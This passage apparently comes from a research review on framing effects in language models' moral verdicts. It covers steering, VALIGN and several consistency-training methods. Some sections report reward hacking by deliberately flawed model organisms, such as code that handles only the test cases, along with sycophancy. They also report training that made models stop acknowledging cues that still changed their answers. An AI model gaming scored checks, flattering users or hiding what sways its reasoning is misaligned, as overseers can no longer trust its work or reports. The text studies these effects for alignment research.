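The instructions probably did not make the models more sensitive to framing. With the objectivity instruction, flip rates for all three frames were close to 50%, which is how often two coin tosses differ. This was true even for vividness, which without the instruction had changed answers no more than a paraphrase did. Hwang and colleagues observe that such prompts often shift the models' underlying answers, so many of the flips may come from the instruction rather than the frame. The models also had only 150 tokens for their rationale, which left little room for reasoning.

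In an appendix, Hwang and colleagues also tested a general instruction to rely on one's values. It lowered the overall flip rate in all three models when placed in the system prompt, but only in Qwen when placed before or after the question. Zhang and colleagues told their larger models to work out the complementary probability and base their advice on the underlying odds, which reduced changes from 34.2% to 22.8%. Naming the specific frame may work better than asking for objectivity in general, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

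Reasoning seems to make little difference to how recent large models handle paraphrases. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without reasoning. Ten scenarios had two wordings each, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs in both modes. Two models dropped from ten matching pairs to nine when they reasoned. Over all 100 scenarios, reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts. Ten pairs are too few to detect a modest improvement, and average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

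An instruction that reduces framing effects may also make the model ignore morally relevant facts. To make Llama 3.1 8B less sensitive to consequences, Sauter and Schirmer told it to focus on ethical rules and legal boundaries instead of speculating about a "greater good". On dilemmas that spelled out the benefits of breaking a rule, this instruction reduced the model's willingness to break it more than the strongest setting of their activation steering did. Similarly, an instruction to be objective, intended to make a model disregard emotive language, may also make it disregard the number of lives saved.

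### How VALIGN edits the model's activations

Hwang and colleagues' own remedy, *VALIGN*, combines an instruction with two changes to the model's activations. It makes these changes at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, where the state after the prompt's last token is a long list of numbers, $h$.

1. A system prompt tells the model to step back from the urgency, vividness and emotional pull of the presentation and let its core values guide it.
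2. Under this prompt, the researchers ask the model what values it bases its decisions on. They record the state that the question produces, remove variation due to style, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the value direction $w$.
3. They compare the states for many cases with and without temporal and vivid wording, and find the four directions $v_1,\dots,v_4$ along which the differences vary most.
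4. When the model reads a new case, they add a multiple $\alpha$ of the value direction and then remove whatever lies along the other four:

$$h^* = h + \alpha w, \qquad h' = h^* - \sum_{i=1}^{4}(h^*\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

The table gives the overall flip rates.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Value instruction in the system prompt | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
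| VALIGN | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

For Qwen, the instruction alone achieved nearly all of the reduction. Editing the activations mattered most for Llama. Replacing the edit with random noise raised the flip rate to about 36% in all three models, so disturbing the activations was not enough to reduce it.

Leaving out one component at a time shows what each contributed in Llama. When the value direction was not added, flips under value-tinted narration rose from 12.8% to 28.7%, but flips under the other two frames fell slightly. When the four directions were not removed, flips under temporal framing rose to 45.6%, compared with 30.2% with no remedy. Adding the value direction therefore seems to make the model more sensitive to temporal framing, and removing the four directions has to undo this.

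Hwang and colleagues also report a fall from 86.1% to 38.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. The 86.1% figure is hard to accept as a framing effect because it was nearly the same for all three frames and far above the 50% that random answers would produce.

### Is "right now" only a frame?

Temporal framing had its largest effect in medical triage, where it flipped 79% of Llama's decisions, 56% of Mistral's and 55% of Qwen's. In the moral dilemmas, it flipped fewer of Llama's and Mistral's decisions than a paraphrase did.

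Triage is the one domain in which time is the main criterion. A patient who will die within minutes goes before one whose condition will matter in several months. The researchers' rewriting instructions kept the type of each consequence fixed but made it happen sooner or later, which changes the facts of the case. If "right now" means that a patient is in immediate danger, the model should switch to that patient, and a remedy that prevents the switch is harmful.

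If the text already describes each patient's condition in enough detail to settle who goes first, the time words should add nothing. The models do not seem to have used such details well. In the appendix on accuracy, they chose the right patient in 46% to 50% of triage cases with temporal framing, which is about chance. VALIGN made many decisions more stable but not much more accurate, with Llama choosing correctly in 50.0% of these cases, Mistral in 52.5% and Qwen in 54.2%.

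Llama also scored exactly 50.0% under vivid framing. FRAGILE includes every case twice, the second time with the labels swapped. If the score covers both versions, a model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50% and never flip. The published accuracy and flip rates cannot rule out that Llama did this in triage.

The role conflicts come closer to testing responsiveness, because Hwang and colleagues describe them as mainly about weighing levels of obligation. The table shows accuracy on the framed cases before and after VALIGN.

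| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 56.0% → 48.1% | 60.9% → 42.1% | 56.8% → 62.4% |
| Temporal slice | 64.7% → 50.4% | 62.8% → 62.4% | 54.9% → 71.4% |
| Narrative vividness | 59.4% → 54.5% | 62.8% → 62.8% | 59.0% → 60.2% |

Llama's flips fell the most and it lost accuracy under every frame, as one would expect from flattening. Qwen became steadier and more accurate. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the value direction may conflict with what the task requires, and conclude that how well the method works depends on the domain.

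None of this tests responsiveness directly. A direct test would change a patient's condition, or the urgency of a duty, and check whether the verdict still changes as it should under VALIGN. This check is especially important because the researchers derived the four directions partly from texts in which urgent language and urgent need are hard to separate, so removing the influence of one may remove the influence of the other.

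### Turning sensitivity to context up and down

Sauter and Schirmer used activation steering on the three kinds of context in their dataset: consequences, suffering and close relationships. For each kind, they subtracted Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the original dilemma from those on the altered version. They averaged these differences into a direction $s$, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the change had made the model more willing to break the rule. They then added $s$ to the model's activations with a strength $\alpha$ between −5 and 5, and rescaled the resulting vector to its original length.

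On 32 dilemmas not used to find the directions, positive strengths amplified the effect of the added context, and negative strengths cancelled or reversed it. At a strength of −5, a model that had read about the victims' suffering was less willing to break the rule than an untreated model that had not read about it. A single vector can therefore be used to cancel the influence of a consideration that ought to count.

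This depends on steering the altered version and comparing it with an unsteered original, but in practice a developer would usually steer every prompt. Sauter and Schirmer also steered the originals, as a control, so we can use their fitted lines to calculate what would happen if both versions were steered at −5. The first two columns give the change in the probability of breaking the rule, in percentage points, relative to the unsteered original.

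| Added context | Original, steered | Altered version, steered | Gap with steering | Gap without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | −13.1 | −2.1 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| Emotion | −15.1 | −10.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Relationship | −10.5 | −2.7 | 7.8 | 6.3 |

On this estimate, the steered model would respond to the added context about as much as before, because adding the same vector to two states leaves the difference between them unchanged at that layer, apart from the rescaling. It would be more reluctant to break rules in both versions. Such steering reduces the differences between verdicts only when it is strong enough to push nearly every case to the same side, or when a developer applies it only to prompts that mention suffering or family. VALIGN's removal step, by contrast, deletes any difference between two cases that lies along the chosen directions, even at weak settings.

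Sauter and Schirmer report that steering lowered scores by 1 to 3 percentage points on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics, but the loss on one part of the ethics test was larger. With sensitivity to emotion turned down to −5, accuracy on commonsense moral judgments fell from 70.8% to 58.6%, while the average over all five parts fell only from 65.5% to 62.8%. Two of the five parts stayed at about 50% whatever the steering, so they could not have shown any damage.

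## Can training remove framing effects and keep responses to what matters?

Instructions and steering have to be applied every time a model runs, whereas training changes the model itself. The usual approach is consistency training, which uses the model's own answers as training targets. Researchers have mostly tried it on factual questions, to stop models from adopting a user's mistaken opinion. Because these questions have known answers, the experiments can also show whether a trained model still changes its answer when it should.

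### The clean answer as the target

Suppose a user asks whether to lie to the angry neighbour and adds, "I think honesty always comes first." Without that sentence, the question is a *clean prompt*. The developer records the model's reply to the clean prompt, then trains the model to give the same reply when the sentence is present. If $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the same prompt with the cue added, and $y$ the reply to $x$, training minimises

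$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x')$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x')$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the reply $y$ to $x'$.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method and tested it on GPT-3.5 with multiple-choice questions. In the training prompts, the user suggested a randomly chosen answer, which was sometimes correct. If every suggestion had been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user proposed.

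Before training, a wrong suggestion raised the chance that the model would give that answer by 23 percentage points. After training, the increase was 3 points, even on kinds of task that the training had not included. As a control, training the model on its own replies to prompts without a suggestion reduced the effect only to 16 points. The main training also reduced the average effect of eight other kinds of bias from 43 points to 27.

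Training hardly changed position bias. When the model chose the better of two texts, swapping their order altered 51% of its choices before training and 49% after. Chua and colleagues suspect this is because the prompt contains no added text that the model could learn to ignore. The same problem arises with many moral frames. A developer can delete a user's opinion from a prompt, but two options must appear in some order, and an account of a quarrel must have a narrator.

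Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, moved the target inside the model. Their version trains the activations on the cued prompt to match those that the original model had on the clean one:

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\bigl\lVert h_{t,l}(x') - h^{0}_{t,l}(x) \bigr\rVert^2$$

$h_{t,l}$ is the list of activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $h^0$ is the same list before training. The average covers only the final stretch of text that the two prompts share. As a preliminary check, the researchers copied the clean activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed prompts with a misleading suggestion. The model resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying.

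In tests on Gemma and Gemini models, the output and activation versions reduced sycophancy about equally well, and the output version did not lower scores on general-knowledge questions. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, matched other internal quantities, such as the attention weight on each word, and reduced sycophancy more than the output version did. All the internal versions require the two prompts to share text, but a quarrel retold in the third person may share little with the original except the closing question.

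### Matching the verdict and leaving the rest free

Training on whole replies also teaches a model not to mention the cue, since the clean reply never does. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found this side effect in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. After this training, the models acknowledged the cue far less often when it still changed their answers. The remaining influence would then be harder to notice in the model's reasoning.

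Their alternative, *rate matching*, uses reinforcement learning, which makes replies with higher rewards more likely. The developer samples many replies to each version of a prompt and measures how often they show one chosen behaviour. Reply $i$ then earns

$$r_i = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T_i - p)$$

where $p$ is the rate of the behaviour in this version, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the target rate, and $T_i$ is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if not. Say a model recommends lying in 40% of replies when the user hints at wanting to lie, and in 5% when there is no hint. A reply to the first version that recommends lying earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that does not earns 0.35 × 0.4 = +0.14. The pressure continues until the rates agree. The wording and the reasoning never enter the formula.

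For types of cue not covered in training, rate matching reduced cue-following as much as output training did in Llama, and more than output training did in GPT OSS. Both models largely continued to mention the cue. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for output training, but it required 128 replies to each version of every question.

The target can also be the average rate over all versions, so that no version has to be the clean one. That would suit option order and the narrator's identity. Imran and colleagues describe this possibility, but in their experiments the target always came from a clean prompt. Rate matching does not prevent flattening either, since a stock answer produces equal rates everywhere.

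### Does resistance to cues extend to reasons?

A user's suggestion is sometimes right, but the original tests of these methods did not include correct suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) included them in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models on the same data with the output, activation, attention and rate-matching versions. They then took questions that the models got wrong unaided and added a suggestion that named either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both much less often, and the two declines differed by no more than 7 percentage points under any method.

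It is debatable whether this is damage. "I believe the answer is B" contains no argument for B, and such suggestions were right only a fifth of the time in the training data. A model that does not know the answer can hardly tell a good suggestion from a bad one, so ignoring both may be sensible.

The researchers placed every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, the activation and attention versions removed less than a tenth of the cue-following. Training with cues at several positions helped, but in Llama it halved the improvement for cues that came first. This is a concern for moral framing, because a model trained to discount a slanted opening might still be swayed by the same slant at the end of the prompt.

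Ignoring evidence would be a clearer fault than ignoring a bare opinion. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. The user pushed back without giving a reason when the model's answer was correct, and supplied a reference note supporting the right answer when it was wrong. The researchers then trained four models to prefer replies that kept the original answer when the user gave no reason to change it.

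In a fact-checking task, this training made Llama 3.1 8B yield to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it also made the model 54 points less likely to correct itself when shown the note. On questions about little-known people and things, the same method reduced yielding by 42 points and improved correction by 10. The loss was therefore common but not inevitable. In three of the four models, the training reduced yielding on all four datasets, but on three of those datasets it also made the model worse at using evidence in at least one format. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, yielded more after the training.

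Adding examples in which the model *should* change its answer helped. In the fact-checking task, Llama then yielded 26 points less often than before training and used the notes slightly more. But this joint training failed to improve both abilities in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar link without any retraining. Sycophancy and useful updating rise and fall together across models, including models with prompts or steering against sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.90 among open models.

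Training can also use known right answers as a safeguard. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added claims such as "90% of people choose A" to questions with two options, and made the claim support the correct answer in exactly half of the training cases. They rewarded correct answers and penalised the model for following a claim to a wrong answer. In Qwen3 4B, accuracy under misleading claims rose from 70.1% to 83.3%, and the model also did well when the claim supported the correct answer.

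The model did so without the claim's help. Before training, a correct claim raised accuracy on the validation questions from 66.2% to 71.3%. After training, accuracy was 80.8% without a claim and 78.3% with a correct one. The model had become better at the questions and no longer benefited from correct claims, as the reward was designed to ensure. The training also reduced a position bias that it had not targeted. Before training, the model was right 92% of the time when the correct option came first and 41% when it came second. Afterwards, the figures were 88% and 63%.

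For moral questions, this method would work only where people agree on the answer. A developer could reward a model for refusing to run over a pedestrian, whatever the prompt says most people think. Close dilemmas, where framing changes verdicts most, have no agreed answer to reward.

### When the clean answer shares the fault

Consistency training without labels assumes that the model's clean answers are worth copying. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when they are not. They used 108 *model organisms*, open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that they had deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Some exploited loopholes in how their work was scored (*reward hacking*), such as by writing code that handled only the test cases. Others gave harmful advice in many areas after training on a narrow set of bad examples, relied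 on accidental patterns in restaurant reviews, or confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often the flaw appeared for the two kinds that compare a clean prompt with a cued one.

| Flaw | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
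| Broadly harmful advice | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Accidental patterns | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Sycophancy fell in only 2 of the 20 runs with the activation version. It fell in 7 of 20 with the output version, which chance could explain. The other five methods had smaller effects but the same tendency. They produce new training answers by, for example, picking the model's most confident reply, keeping replies that agree across formats, or having the model revise its own draft. Training reduced sycophancy in only a quarter of the 174 runs on sycophantic models.

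Africa and Mani derive a condition for amplification that covers methods which sample several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is flawed. If $S_{(k)}$ is the highest of $k$ scores, then

$$P(\text{chosen answer is flawed}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(S_{(k)})\bigr]$$

The best of $k$ answers tends to score higher as $k$ grows. Choosing it makes a flaw more common if higher-scoring answers are more often flawed, and rarer if they are less often flawed, and the effect grows with $k$. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user and the flattering ones always score higher. The best of three then flatters unless none of the three does, which gives 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If flattering answers always scored lower, the best of three would flatter 12.5% of the time. A developer can estimate $\eta$ before training by checking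 a sample of scored answers.

In the experiments, though, the condition explained little. Flawed answers were about equally common at every score, and training on a single answer per prompt often reduced reward hacking as much as choosing among several. The researchers conclude that the main cause is a change in the whole distribution of answers the model trains on. Sycophancy fits this explanation less well, because choosing and revising answers do seem to affect it. Training on one plain answer per prompt changed sycophancy by only −0.7 points, while picking the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points and having the model revise its draft raised it by 7.8.

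The researchers also suggest that reward hacking was easily disrupted because it took many forms. The sycophantic replies, in their view, followed a rigid template of validation and praise, which persisted when the prompt changed and so looked like consistency.

The result is consistent with Irpan and colleagues' success, since they trained ordinary models whose answers to clean prompts were mostly sound. When Africa and Mani compared versions of Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the pretrained models and lowered it by 0.2 points in those already fine-tuned as assistants.

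Even a finished assistant's answer to a clean moral prompt can be unsound. In Huang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a strong bias toward answering "no". Suppose a developer used "Do you leave the call to help?" as the clean prompt, recorded a "no", and trained the model to give the equivalent answer to "Do you stay on the call?" The model's answers would then be consistent, but the training would have turned a bias toward a word into a settled policy of not helping the roommate.

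### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

A model might judge better if training rewarded good moral arguments instead of agreement between answers. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with a small model, Gemma 4 4B. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model argued each dilemma from the standpoint of five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and care ethics.

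The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared its own answers in pairs for the quality of their argument. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward. The researchers then tested the model on existing benchmarks.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, in ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
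| Reply avoids being direct | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Clears both parties to the same quarrel (moral sycophancy) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Order effects fell by more than half, but the model did no better or slightly worse on the other tests. Moral sycophancy stayed about the same. Rescoring the replies with a larger model confirmed that acceptance of the user's framing had risen. The answers also used "must" and "should" more and had fewer clauses beginning with "because" or "though".

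De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest this happens because a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and the premises in the user's message are the easiest to build on. Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect without training. Four chosen examples cut order flips to 2.1% and moral sycophancy to 26.8%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%.

Greater decisiveness might even account for the drop in order flips. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so some flips were random. If a model gave its preferred verdict 92% of the time regardless of order, two answers would differ in about 15% of pairs. At 97%, they would differ in about 6%. These rates are close to the measured ones, even though they assume no order effect. The model also remained sensitive to order in another task. When it compared two arguments written by people, its preference flipped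 with the order in 38.5% of cases after training, up from 29.9%.

The study covers one small model, with one training run per setup, and the drop on fables is modest. But in two further runs, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the hidden reasoning, verdicts again became steadier while judgment did not improve.

### Training invariance only where a detail is irrelevant

None of the methods so far includes a decision about which differences matter in which case. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built that decision into the training data. Working mainly at Meta, they created 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a woman or a man, or a black or a white person. Each pair has one of three labels:

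- *Invariant* pairs, of which there are 1,737, should get the same substance and tone, as when a black and a white user ask for cooking instructions.
- *Dependent* pairs, 379 in all, need different answers, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers.
- *Agnostic* pairs, the remaining 466, allow either approach, as with advice before a blind date.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 replies to a prompt, a separate *reward model* scores their quality, and training favours the replies that score above average. This made the replies more helpful but also more dependent on the race and gender mentioned in the prompt. One reason is that the reward model tended to score identical replies higher under prompts that mentioned a white person or a man. That preference alone would do no harm, because training compares only replies to the same prompt. But the advantage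 was larger for replies written for those prompts than for replies written for the other group. After accounting for the general preference, the reward model therefore scored replies slightly higher under the prompt they had been written for, which encouraged the trained model to tailor its replies to each group.

The researchers tried four ways of linking the two prompts in an invariant pair. *Response matching* compares the model's probabilities for each next word under both prompts and penalises any difference. This is very strict, because it penalises the difference between "she" and "he" and every harmless change of phrasing.

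*Reward symmetrization* uses a program to swap the words for race or gender, scores each reply under both prompts, and trains on the average score. But a reply can have a high average even when its two scores are far apart. A reply that scores 10 for a man and 2 for a woman averages 6, which beats one that scores 5 for both.

*Reward expectation matching* directly penalises the gap between the average scores of the replies to the two prompts. If these averages are $\mu$ and $\mu'$, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu-\mu')^2$. The replies can use different words as long as their average scores match. But a reward model's scores are not on a common scale across prompts. If it adds 3 points to every reply to the prompt about a woman, two identical sets of replies appear to differ in quality.

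*Transformed reward expectation matching* avoids this by comparing both sets under the same prompt. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, let $y'$ be a reply to the other prompt $x'$, and let $\tau$ be the word swap. The penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\bigr)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\bigr)^2$$

Any bonus attached to a prompt appears twice in the same bracket and cancels out.

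On the invariant pairs, ordinary training lowered the ratings for equal substance, equal tone, equal assumptions about ability, and not mentioning irrelevant identity. The transformed method kept the highest ratings of the five and lost little helpfulness. Response matching did well on benchmarks with fixed answers but poorly in free text. When asked about the role of a change management executive, a model trained this way described the man as a "Human resource expert" and the woman as a "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion". All four methods only slowed the growth of bias, and none made the model as even-handed as it was before reinforcement learning.

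To test selectivity, the researchers trained models on a mixture of prompts, applying reward symmetrization or the transformed method only to the invariant pairs. They rewarded ordinary quality on the dependent pairs and on prompts that did not mention anyone's race or gender. This largely worked in free text. Ratings for dependent pairs fell under ordinary training but not under either method, and models trained with either method used relevant demographic details as much as the ordinary model did.

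On multiple-choice questions where the right answer required treating two groups differently, the transformed method scored below ordinary training, which looks like mild flattening. In yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals, it left as large a gap between groups as ordinary training did.

The free-text ratings also have a weakness. The three language models used as judges saw one reply at a time and had to infer what the other person would have been told. Their agreement beyond chance was only fair. A judge that read both replies could check directly whether the advice was the same.

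### What moral framing would require

Applying this approach to moral verdicts would require matching something other than quality scores, because two replies can score equally and reach opposite verdicts. If one well-written reply blames the mother in a quarrel, another clears her, and a reward model gives both 7 points, the penalty is zero. Rate matching fits better here, because a developer can count how often the model blames the mother in each version of the story.

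The word swap would also have to be dropped because, although a program can exchange "he" and "she", no list of substitutions turns a daughter's account into her mother's. Comparing verdict rates avoids the swap but still requires two accounts with the same facts, and software that rewrites stories does not always preserve the facts.

Relevant pairs could also do more in training than they did for Demir and colleagues, who gave them no target of their own because a good answer can adapt in many ways. A moral pair often has a known direction. If $f(x)$ is the probability of recommending a lie when the neighbour will shout, and $f(x^{+})$ the probability when he will beat the friend, a developer could add the penalty

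$$\max\bigl(0,\ \delta-[f(x^{+})-f(x)]\bigr)^2$$

which is zero once the worse threat raises the probability by at least $\delta$. A model with a stock answer escapes every penalty on irrelevant pairs but pays $\delta^2$ on this one. The joint training that Ma and colleagues tried is the nearest existing evidence that such a combination can work, and it worked only some of the time. The margin also needs care, because a model that already recommends lying in 95% of replies has no room to rise by 20 points.

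The hardest change concerns the labels. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, would make them invariant to a user's background only when it isn't relevant to the task, so someone has to decide when it is relevant. Demir and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label each pair under a policy written with domain experts. They call the labels contestable and plan to publish the pairs without the rubrics, to avoid presenting the rubrics as the truth.

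A language model would be an odd choice to label moral pairs, since the training is supposed to correct its reactions to wording. People would be better labellers, provided that they include some who disagree about the moral relevance of kinship or of the difference between doing and allowing harm. A developer could train only on the pairs that these people label alike and treat the rest as agnostic, with no penalty whether or not the model's response changes within a pair.

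A model's answers to disputed pairs may change even if those pairs are left out of training. A model that learns to ignore whether a neighbour or a colleague tells the story may also start to ignore whether the person in need is a sister. The developer would have to measure the model's answers to the disputed pairs before and after training and publish any shift. If a model has one defined role, the institution that uses it can settle some of these labels openly. A hospital could declare kinship irrelevant to who is treated first, but the maker of a personal assistant would have no such authority over its users' families.

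Even the rule for doubtful cases favours one moral view. In the demographic dataset, labellers who chose "dependent" had to cite the specific content that should differ. If moral labellers followed the same rule, anyone who thinks a sister has a special claim would have to prove it, and the impartialist view would prevail whenever nobody could. The opposite rule would put the burden of proof on the impartialist.
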